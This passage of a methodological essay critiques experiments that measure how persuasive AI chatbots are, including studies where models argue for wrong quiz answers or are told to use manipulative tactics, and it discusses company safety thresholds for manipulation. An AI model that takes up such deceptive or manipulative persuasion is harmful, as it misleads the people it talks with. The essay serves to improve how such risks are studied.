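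Demand effects are harder to dismiss. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI, but many could have guessed, since the AI replied within a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. If people are more or less likely to agree with a partner they believe is an AI, that would affect the comparison.

The AI's speed also seems to explain its advantage. In one condition, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between AI and people.

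Slowing the AI also made it seem more human to participants and may have given them more time to think of objections, so the experiment doesn't prove that claims account for the AI's advantage. But it does limit what we can conclude from the 4.6 points. They are good evidence that AI is more persuasive in a text chat where it can write as much as it likes, but no evidence that it makes a better case in the same number of words.

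The chat software may also have added to the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would have been faster.

### Counting the pennies

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

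Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as AI being more than three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence lead, because the ratio depends on the control group's average donation and the lead does not. The control group had only 341 people. If chance made its average 3 pence too low, the real effects would be 18.3 and 3.6 pence, and the AI would be five times as effective. If the average was 3 pence too high, the AI would be 2.5 times as effective.

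Measuring persuasion by how many pence participants donate avoids the risk that they misread a rating scale, and participants who donate just to be polite lose money by doing so. But it is easy to give away £1 received only a few minutes earlier. Canvassers may also be more persuasive in speech than in text.

### A quiz with right answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Participants earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for success. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

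This removes several artifacts. An anchor can't pull participants partway towards an answer, participants can't interpret the scale differently, and anyone who agrees with a bad argument out of politeness loses money. However, results from quiz questions may not apply to political convictions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. About half of the persuaders' tasks were truthful and half deceptive, so a participant who ignored the persuader would still agree with it about half the time. Relative to that baseline, Claude increased agreement by about 17.5 points and human persuaders by about 10.

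| | Claude | People | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

Most of Claude's apparent talent for deception may be a ceiling effect. Its lead over human persuaders seems three times as large when it argues for wrong answers as when it argues for right ones. But people who took the quiz alone already got about 70% right, so truthful persuaders had little room to raise scores. The difference is much smaller when measured in odds, which account for this limit. The odds that a quiz taker chose the answer Claude argued for were about 1.4 times the odds for human persuaders when the answer was right, and about 1.5 times when it was wrong.

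Claude's average lead also depended on the length of the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead and lost about a point of its lead with each question, while the human persuaders remained about equally persuasive throughout. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust Claude after catching it out. With three questions instead of ten, the average lead would have been about 12 points instead of 8.

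A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders had taken part in the earlier study, with different participants. Still, the initial finding that AI beats people was about particular models.

### Which model persuades most?

Chen and colleagues compared seven models from four companies, with 19,145 participants across two studies. The chatbots argued about either the American minimum wage or lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side and compared it with the share in a control group that saw an unrelated video or, in some cases, a blank page.

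A Claude model came first on both issues in both studies. If the four companies' models had been equally persuasive, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of the same company coming first all four times. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7 more people in a hundred on the minimum wage, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2. Claude's lead over Grok is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-5 could be.

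The instructions mattered more than these differences suggest. Half the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the other half got an information prompt that told them to rely on facts and evidence. The second study gave these results, averaged over both issues and both directions of argument.

| | Plain prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
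| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with one prompt and last with the other. Its standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so its exact ranks are uncertain, but GPT-4.1 also did clearly worse with the information prompt in the first study. A ranking of models therefore depends on the instructions they were given. This also affects the comparison with human persuaders. Every model in the attitude experiments was instructed to provide information, so the GPT models may have been able to persuade people more effectively with different instructions.

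Anchoring probably doesn't explain the ranking. Participants answered on a five-point scale labeled in words, and across 4,790 conversations the use of sources and numbers had almost no association with how much their answers changed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the strong link between checkable claims and persuasion in the contest with people, because a checkable claim needn't contain a number and the two teams measured different things. Neither association proves causation, since a chatbot may change its approach when someone starts to agree. That could explain why suggestions such as signing a petition had the strongest association with persuasion in this study.

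The chatbots also outperformed a campaign video on immigration, with opinion shifts of 20.3 points compared with 13.5 for the video. Drift may not cancel out in this comparison, because a conversation takes longer than a 30-to-60-second video and gives people more time to reconsider.

### Few messages, few issues

A model never writes the same argument twice, so an experiment tests a sample of its messages as well as a sample of people. If every message has its own readers, the uncertainty in a model's average effect is

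standard error = √(message variance ÷ number of messages + reader variance ÷ number of readers)

Suppose the true effects of a model's messages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and readers' answers have a standard deviation of 15. The table compares two equally persuasive models with 1,000 readers each.

| Messages per model | Readers per message | Standard error of the difference between models |
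|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 points |

If each model wrote only one message, a 4-point gap between identical models would not be unusual. Even a million readers would hardly help, because the researcher would learn a lot about the two messages but little about the models. A study with many messages can compare models with few readers per message, but having only three readers per argument, as in Anthropic's 2024 study, makes it hard to tell which message was best.

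In conversation experiments, every participant gets different messages, so the number of issues is what mainly limits the precision of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect has a standard error of 1.4 points on the minimum wage alone but 5.1 points when Chen and colleagues average over issues and directions, because effects varied so much between them. The larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty about the model's effect on a new issue. Comparisons between models are less uncertain, because an issue on which people are easily persuaded increases every model's effect.

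### Why winners do worse the second time

The model or message that scores highest in a test tends to be both good and lucky. It is unlikely to be as lucky when researchers test it again, so its score usually falls. This is the same regression to the mean that occurs with participants.

The 132 survey workers, who held about eight conversations each, show how large the effect could be. If they were all equally persuasive, with a true effect of 4.7 points, and the result of a single conversation had a standard deviation of 20 points, each worker's average would have a standard error of about 7 points. The best worker would be expected to score around 23, and about a dozen would appear to beat the AI's average of 13.9. On a retest, that dozen would be expected to average about 4.7.

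Hackenburg and colleagues therefore moved each person's estimate towards their group's average, more so when there was less data. After this correction, the most persuasive human scored 9.9. The correction can also hide someone who really is exceptionally persuasive, so they checked the raw estimates. Only 3 of 318 exceeded the AI's average by more than the usual margin of error, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could have produced.

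The tournament is a better way to find talented people because the researchers tested its winners again in new conversations. They invited roughly the best tenth of 1,154 survey workers to the main experiment, where this group scored 2.5 points more than the random group. Luck in the tournament can't explain that difference, though higher pay and more practice might.

Prompts are selected in a similar way. The information prompt was the best of eight strategies in the large British experiments, 2.26 points ahead of a plain prompt. When Chen and colleagues reused it in two studies, it was ahead by less than a point on the minimum wage and behind on immigration both times. Some of its original lead may have been luck, but Chen and colleagues think the choice of models is a more likely reason for the difference, which fits the prompt's opposite effects on Claude and GPT.

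Choosing the best-performing model does not bias the result if the researcher then measures that model on new people. The donation experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 because it had done best in the earlier experiments, and the 14.7 pence figure comes entirely from new conversations.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Companies now use persuasion experiments to decide whether a model is safe to release. The most detailed public example is a March 2026 study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and dietary supplements.

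Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, chatted with the model or turned over information cards, and then rated their view again. The model had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The scoring reduces each person's change to a yes or no. Opponents count only if they cross 50. For people who already leaned the AI's way, the study's general definition of "strengthened" counts any further movement, but its detailed rules require them to cover at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone at 60 has to reach 80. This allows for people near the end of the scale having less room to move, but it ignores smaller changes.

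The cards were slanted too, so no participant received a neutral text or no text at all. Persuading people more than the cards did is therefore harder for the AI than persuading them at all. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios for the model that was instructed to manipulate.

| | After cards | After the AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 |
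| Flipped, finance | 35% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

The last three rows show how much the ranking of subjects depends on the cards. The AI strengthened more people's views on health than on finance, yet its odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, because the finance cards strengthened hardly anyone's views. If the health cards had flipped only as many people's views as the policy cards did, the AI's odds ratio for flipping views on health would have been 2.7 instead of 1.4, and health would have looked more vulnerable than policy.

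A figure of 1.04 means that the AI and the cards did equally well among people who already leaned the AI's way, not that the AI had no effect on them. The study can't give a persuasion effect in the sense used for the British experiments, because we don't know how many people would have moved without the AI or the cards.

The score doesn't separate manipulation from honest argument either. On public policy, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two versions changed people's views about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), adds that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

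### Thresholds and rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out when the company must act. A model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this level exploratory. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level, but it has published no number for them, so outsiders can't check how close a given odds ratio comes.

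For other kinds of misuse, the framework measures harm against a world without generative AI, and it intends the same baseline here. Slanted cards suit that purpose because someone who wants to mislead voters could already print leaflets, and the aim is to measure how much AI adds. But the measured difference then depends on how persuasive the cards are.

When Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro for release, it reported that the model's results did not come near the alert thresholds and did not differ significantly from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance because the test was small. If about 210 people per model started out opposed to the position the model argued for, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points in the share who switched sides. It had only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55%.

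Other companies handle persuasion differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

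The EU AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both define manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, which researchers can't ethically produce in an experiment. Companies therefore have to infer unmeasured harm from harmless effects, such as changes in slider ratings or small donations, and any artifacts in the experiment carry over into that inference.

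### Is it worse to overstate or to understate?

The harm from overestimating or underestimating a model's danger depends on how much damage the model could do compared with what safeguards cost. Suppose that releasing a dangerously manipulative model without safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards work. A company should then apply them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the true chance is 5%, an estimate of 20% leads to the right decision, but an estimate of 1% leads to the wrong one. If the damage were only twice the cost, the threshold would be 50%, and an overestimate could do as much harm as an underestimate.

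For severe harm, then, understating a model's capability is usually the worse mistake, especially when a company publishes the model's weights, because it can't take them back. Google partly accepts this reasoning. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it treats the model as though it had. That rule protects people only if Google recognises how much its tests could have missed. A weak prompt, persuasive cards, a ceiling effect or a small sample can each produce a reassuring result from a dangerous model.

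Overstating how persuasive AI is matters more when the remedy also does harm. Suppose governments restricted what chatbots may say about vaccines or elections because of a measured effect, half of which came from participants being polite. The restrictions would also block accurate information that people might have learned from the chatbots.

Overstating one model's persuasiveness can also make the next model's improvement look too small. Suppose an old model changes the minds of 45% of opponents but scores 52% by luck, and its successor changes the minds of 53% and is measured accurately. A company that looks only for improvement over the last model would see a rise of 1 point instead of the real 8.

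## What would a sound experiment look like?

Suppose a team wants to know whether model A is more persuasive than model B on 20 British policy issues. It has about £20,000 and wants to be able to detect a difference of 2 points on a 0–100 scale. The plan below would take about five weeks. The prices are invented and leave out salaries and the cost of running the models.

| Stage | People | Price each | Cost |
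|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2,800 | £1.50 | £4,200 |
| Conversation, two weeks later | 2,100 | £5 | £10,500 |
| Donation, straight after the conversation | 2,100 | £1 | £2,100 |
| Last survey, three weeks after that | 1,430 | £1.50 | £2,145 |
| Interviews | 30 | £20 | £600 |

In the main session, 900 people talk with model A, 900 with model B and 300 with a chatbot about something harmless.

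### Asking early, with several questions

The team draws one issue at random for each person before the first survey. If Omar's issue is a tax on frequent flyers, his survey contains four questions about that tax, mixed in with sixteen about other policies and a few about shopping and television. Four questions on each of the 20 issues would add up to 80, and he might well stop reading them.

Two weeks later, Omar has probably forgotten his exact answers, so he can't easily repeat them to look consistent. He also has little reason to connect the survey with the chatbot. The delay may therefore reduce the shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found when people answered twice. But they varied the distance between the questions only within a single survey, so we can't tell from their results whether two weeks is enough. A team with less money could ask the first set of questions at the start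 of the main session instead.

Some people who take the first survey won't return for the next one. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports that about 75% of people who had completed an online survey answered the next one, compared with 35% by telephone. The team therefore starts with 2,800 people to end up with 2,100. It assigns people to a chatbot only when they return, so dropout before then can't make the groups unequal.

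The four questions are meant to reduce random error. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued in *The Strength of Issues* that people's policy opinions look much more stable when researchers average answers to several questions. In Broockman and colleagues' canvassing experiment on abortion attitudes, the correlation between earlier and later answers was about 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for a combined index.

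The team shouldn't count on 0.9. Freeder and colleagues (2018) note that the argument about stable opinions applies at least to broad areas of policy, but a tax on frequent flyers is a narrow issue. If each question correlates at 0.5 with itself two weeks later, and the errors are independent, the average of four questions should reach 0.8. A pilot with 100 people would show whether it does. Two of the four questions should be worded so that agreement means opposing the tax.

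### Tossing a coin for the side

The experimenters randomly assign the chatbot to argue for or against Omar's tax, whatever he said in the first survey. If it always argued against his initial view, regression to the mean would look like persuasion. If it always argued for the policy, the comparison would favour whichever model was better at defending policies, which might not be the better persuader overall.

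Suppose these are the average final answers on the tax, after adjusting for first answers.

| What the chatbot did | Average final answer |
|---|---|
| Argued for the tax | 62 |
| Argued against the tax | 46 |
| Chatted about something harmless | 50 |

The two sides end up 16 points apart, so the average persuasion effect is half of that, 8 points. This calculation doesn't need the neutral group, because anything that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction cancels out between the two sides. Comparing each side with the neutral group shows that the case for the tax moved people by 12 points and the case against it by only 4.

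When a chatbot argues one side to some participants and the opposite side to others, economists would call each group an active control for the other. Haaland and colleagues recommend active controls partly because receiving information has side effects, such as drawing attention to a subject or provoking an emotional response. These effects should be similar in groups that receive different information about the same subject. A wish to please still biases the comparison, because it pushes answers towards whichever side the chatbot took.

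Assigning sides at random makes the measured effect smaller than in a study that always argues against participants' views, because many participants hear a case for what they already believe and have little room to move further towards it. The team also has to find 20 issues on which it is willing to let a model argue either side. If model B refuses to defend some positions, those conversations must still count towards its score, because otherwise B would be judged only on the positions it readily argues.

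### What should the neutral group talk about?

Even a harmless topic can affect the answers. Someone who has just planned a cheap weekend in Lisbon with a chatbot may view a tax on flights less favorably.

*Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. It recommends averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly what the placebo has to adjust for, and it used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 of them. The team can do something similar in an afternoon by listing 100 topics, from houseplants to board games, and drawing one for each person. A topic that happens to skew responses would then reach only about three people.

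A placebo can also identify the people in the control group who would have taken part in the treatment. Suppose canvassers reach a fifth of the people on their list and move them by 5 percentage points. The difference between the full treatment and control groups is then only 1 point, and Broockman and colleagues calculate that detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers also visit the control group to talk about something else, such as recycling, researchers can compare only the people in each group who opened the door, and about 3,200 responses are enough. The chatbot team gets the same benefit by assigning people to groups after they have opened the chat window and typed a greeting.

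The team can compare A with B without another group. To claim that the conversation itself persuades, it would also need a group that reads the same reasons as plain text. A text group of 300 people would add about £2,100 to the cost of the first survey and the main session.

An experiment meant to support a claim about elections should compare AI with what campaigns already do, and include the people who never see the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of chatbots with that of standard campaign practice, accounting for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 1 in 100 of those invited talk to it, while a leaflet moves its readers by 1 point and 20 in 100 read it. Averaged over everyone the campaign approached,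 the leaflet's effect is 0.2 points and the chatbot's is 0.1. The UK AI Security Institute considers it uncertain how far people would have long, detailed conversations with a chatbot without being paid.

### Many instructions, and some conversations without numbers

Each of the 1,800 people who talk with A or B has a different conversation, so no single message can decide the result. The choice of instructions could still change which model wins. GPT-5 came first with one prompt and last with another in the experiments on the minimum wage and immigration. The team therefore writes 40 sets of instructions and uses each equally often with both models. If A's lead varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 3 points, testing one set leaves an uncertainty of 3 points however many people take part. Testing 40 sets reduces it to about half a point.

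Language models can easily produce many versions of an argument. Argyle and colleagues recommend using them this way so that researchers can separate differences that matter from incidental features of one message. Hackenburg and colleagues drew the instructions for one condition of their first petition study from 200 randomly generated prompts.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used a large sample of texts in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They collected 10,008 paragraphs on 100 political propositions, some written by people alone and some with help from one of three AI models, and had 10,017 readers judge the writers. They analysed the ratings with mixed-effects models, which can treat particular issues or texts as draws from a larger pool. AI help made writers seem more extreme and more confident, and all three models distorted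 readers' perceptions of nearly every quality in the same direction.

To check for numeric anchors, the team picks a fifth of each model's conversations at random. In these, software rejects any reply that contains a percentage and has the model rewrite it without one. Pooling both models, the team could detect a change in persuasion of about 2.5 points. If people's views shift less without the percentages, the cause could be the loss of an anchor or of good evidence. To separate these explanations, the team could replace a figure with a different true one, or add an irrelevant number, in some of the remaining conversations. This step needs no extra participants, and it is the first to drop if time is short because anchors are a smaller risk when people rate policies.

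### One real choice

Right after the final questions, Omar decides whether £1 from the team goes to an organisation that campaigns for the tax or to one that campaigns against it. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar pair. Its researchers truthfully told people that they would be assigned to decide on a donation to either a pro-immigrant or an anti-immigrant organisation, which made the researchers look less partisan.

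Persuasion does affect such choices. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could move a donation from the organisation behind the petition to another charity. Talking to the AI raised the share who left the donation with the original organisation by 11.3 percentage points in the first study and 6.1 in the second.

The donation won't settle which model is better. With 900 people per model and an even split between the organisations, the team can reliably detect a difference between A and B only if it is at least about 6.6 percentage points. For the two models together, it can detect an average effect of about 3.3 points, which is enough to check whether the conversations affect anything besides slider ratings. Finding a suitable pair of organisations for each of the 20 issues may be harder.

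### A last survey that looks like someone else's

Three weeks later, Omar is invited to a survey on various subjects that repeats the four questions about the tax. Haaland and Roth developed this method to reduce demand effects, and Haaland and colleagues explain how they hid the connection between the two surveys. They worked with a market research company whose members regularly receive survey invitations, and the invitation mentioned only the pay and the length. The follow-up survey had a different consent form and began with questions about the respondents, then asked about unrelated issues.

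The disguise conflicts with the duty to tell participants what was done to them. If the team explains at the end of the main session that the chatbot was instructed to argue one side, Omar will recognise the tax questions later, and the explanation may undo some of the persuasion. If the team waits, he may spend three weeks believing something false. A reasonable compromise is to check the chatbot's claims, correct any serious errors immediately and give the full explanation after the last survey, provided an ethics committee agrees.

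About 70% of those invited might answer. That is enough to tell whether much of the average effect has lasted, but not to rank the models again. If model A's lead has shrunk from 2 points to 1, detecting it would take about 3,500 returning participants per model.

### How many people does it take?

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *SD*² × (1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*²

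Here *d* is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, *SD* is the standard deviation of the final answers, and *r* is the correlation between first and final answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally persuasive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d*. To detect a difference of 2 points when the standard deviation is 25, the team needs 2,450 people per model if it ignores the first answers. If it adjusts for the first answers and they correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, it needs about 880 per model, so recruiting 900 leaves room to lose 2% of them.

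The first survey costs £3,600 for the two model groups and saves the team £15,500 by avoiding the need to pay another 3,100 people £5 each for a conversation. The pilot is also worth its small cost, because the team will need 1,840 people per model if the correlation turns out to be only 0.5.

The formula assumes that each person discusses one issue, that answers vary equally in both groups, and that dropouts don't distort the comparison. It also covers only the average over all participants and issues, and testing narrower claims requires far more people.

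| Claim | People per model |
|---|---|
| A leads by 2 points overall | 880 |
| A leads by 2 points among a quarter of participants, such as one party's voters | 3,530 |
| A's lead is 2 points larger among women than among men | 3,530 |
| A's lead is 1 point larger among women than among men | 14,100 |
| A leads by 2 points on the tax on frequent flyers | 17,600 |

With 900 people per model, only 45 discuss each issue with model A, so the team shouldn't conclude much about which issues A is most persuasive on.

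The 880 people per model are also enough only for a claim about these 20 issues. To claim that A is more persuasive on British policy in general, the team has to treat the issues as a sample. Suppose A's true lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of detecting an average lead of 2 points then falls from 80% to about 66%, and the team needs about 1,450 people per model to bring it back to 80%. If the standard deviation is more than about 3.2 points, no number of participants can bring it back to 80%, and the team needs more issues. The same reasoning applies to the 40 sets of instructions.

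### Writing the analysis plan first

The team now has three outcomes, 20 issues and many possible subgroups to compare, so some difference will probably look striking by chance. If A and B were equally persuasive, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference 40% of the time.

Researchers often leave out part of what they measured. Poliscidata summarises a study by Annie Franco and colleagues that compared political scientists' questionnaires with their published papers. About 60% of the papers reported fewer outcomes than the questionnaire contained, 30% reported fewer experimental conditions, and about 80% left out at least one outcome or condition.

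Before collecting any data, the team publishes a plan. It names one main result, the difference between A and B in average movement towards the side argued, adjusted for participants' first answers. It also gives the exact wording of the questions and instructions, the versions of the models and the date recruitment stops. All other results are secondary, and the team will report them whether or not they are interesting.

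The plan must also cover dropouts, because a model can look more persuasive than it is if it drives some people away. Suppose models A and B would each move people by 10 points on average if everyone finished, but B irritates one person in twenty so much that they close the window. Had they stayed, they would have moved 10 points in the opposite direction. The people who remain with B move by about 11.1 points on average, so B seems to lead by 1.1. Filling in each missing answer with that person's first answer reduces B's apparent lead to 0.5 but doesn't eliminate it.

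The plan should therefore require the team to report how many people left each group, how they had answered the first survey, and how extreme the missing answers would have to be to reverse the result. The first survey is essential because, without it, two groups could lose quite different people without anyone noticing. Commercial and administrative data may not reveal the difference. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which such data explained only 0.5% of the variation in whom people wanted as president.

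### Is more persuasion better or worse?

If model A shifts opinions 2 points more than model B, researchers still don't know whether A's users are better informed or more misled. *DeliberationBench* instead tests whether AI moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again.

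Hewitt and two colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the topics, and the rest discussed travel. The models were not instructed to persuade. Across proposals, average opinion shifts after the conversations about the topics tended to go the same way as shifts in the polls, while shifts in the travel group showed no clear association with those in the polls.

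The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants judged them quite differently. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, such as accuracy and enjoyment. Opinions moved closer together in the polls but spread slightly further apart after the AI conversations, though this increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

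Agreement with a poll is a useful sign of good influence, but doesn't prove it. A model could move people in the same direction as the poll for bad reasons, or score badly because it gave them better information than the poll's experts did. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise against training models to match the polls. They also left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, so the standard can go out of date. And since the polls compare answers before and after deliberation, part of the measured change may come from people simply reconsidering their answers, though that is arguably a purpose of deliberation.

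To add this comparison to its own results, the team would need extra groups who discuss the issues freely with A and B, because its chatbots argue for a randomly assigned side. It would also need many issues. With only 20, a correlation between AI shifts and poll shifts must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and random error in both sets of shifts makes such a correlation harder to find.

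### Reading what people typed

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that even a well-run trial of short-term attitude change is not enough. It draws on transcripts from the 2024 experiment in which Costello and colleagues first had a chatbot argue with people about conspiracy theories. Given one paragraph of instructions, the chatbot wrote 1.4 million words. It often behaved like a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing, asking open questions and summarising what the person had said, though nobody had told it to use that method. The researchers therefore didn't control the treatment, and Wardle and colleagues ask what exactly the experiment tested.

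The transcripts also show differences that are lost in slider ratings. Among people who said they remained unconvinced, some just reported that they hadn't changed their minds, while others were furious. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Several treated the chatbot as naive, like someone who believes whatever the government says. All of them could score zero, but the angry ones may trust the next chatbot less or hold their belief more firmly.

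The objection about control matters less for the comparison between A and B, because random assignment still shows which model moves people more, provided the team treats the conversations as a sample and doesn't claim to know which part of them worked. Transcripts can't replace that comparison, because someone may argue fiercely and still move 10 points, or agree politely and not move at all. The angry quotations also come only from people who reported that they weren't persuaded, so they can't be used to estimate how common such anger is.

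Transcripts and interviews can explain a result that the trial only records. If A wins, two readers who don't know anyone's scores could each read the same 120 randomly chosen conversations and note where people concede a point, object or lose patience. At 15 minutes per conversation, this would take the two readers 60 hours in total. Wardle and colleagues recommend fixing the method for choosing and coding transcripts in advance, as with the outcome measures. They also warn against publishing all transcripts by default, because people disclose their health and politics in them and may be recognisable even without a name.

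Anyone who has discussed the tax with a researcher will recognize the purpose of the disguised final survey. The team therefore picks 60 people at random before the main session, leaves them out of that survey, and interviews 30 of them within a few days. The interviewer asks what they thought the chatbot was, what they thought it was meant to get them to do, and why they answered as they did. People are often wrong about their own reasons, but the interviewer can still find out whether, for example, half of them misunderstood the question.

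### A checklist for published studies

- What did the comparison group do, and did its members have the same chance to reconsider the issue?
- Did chance decide who talked with which persuader, and which side it argued?
- Did participants give their view of the issue, or did they rate the argument?
- Where did people start on the scale, and how much room did they have to move?
- Did the argument contain numbers in the same units as the answer?
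- How many issues, instructions and messages lie behind each model's score?
- Do the researchers give a margin of error for the difference between two models, or only for each model separately?
- How many people left each group after random assignment, and how did the researchers treat their missing answers?
- Could participants guess the answer the researchers hoped for, and did anyone measure an action or ask again later?
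- Did the researchers publish their main comparison before they saw the data, and is it the one in the headline?
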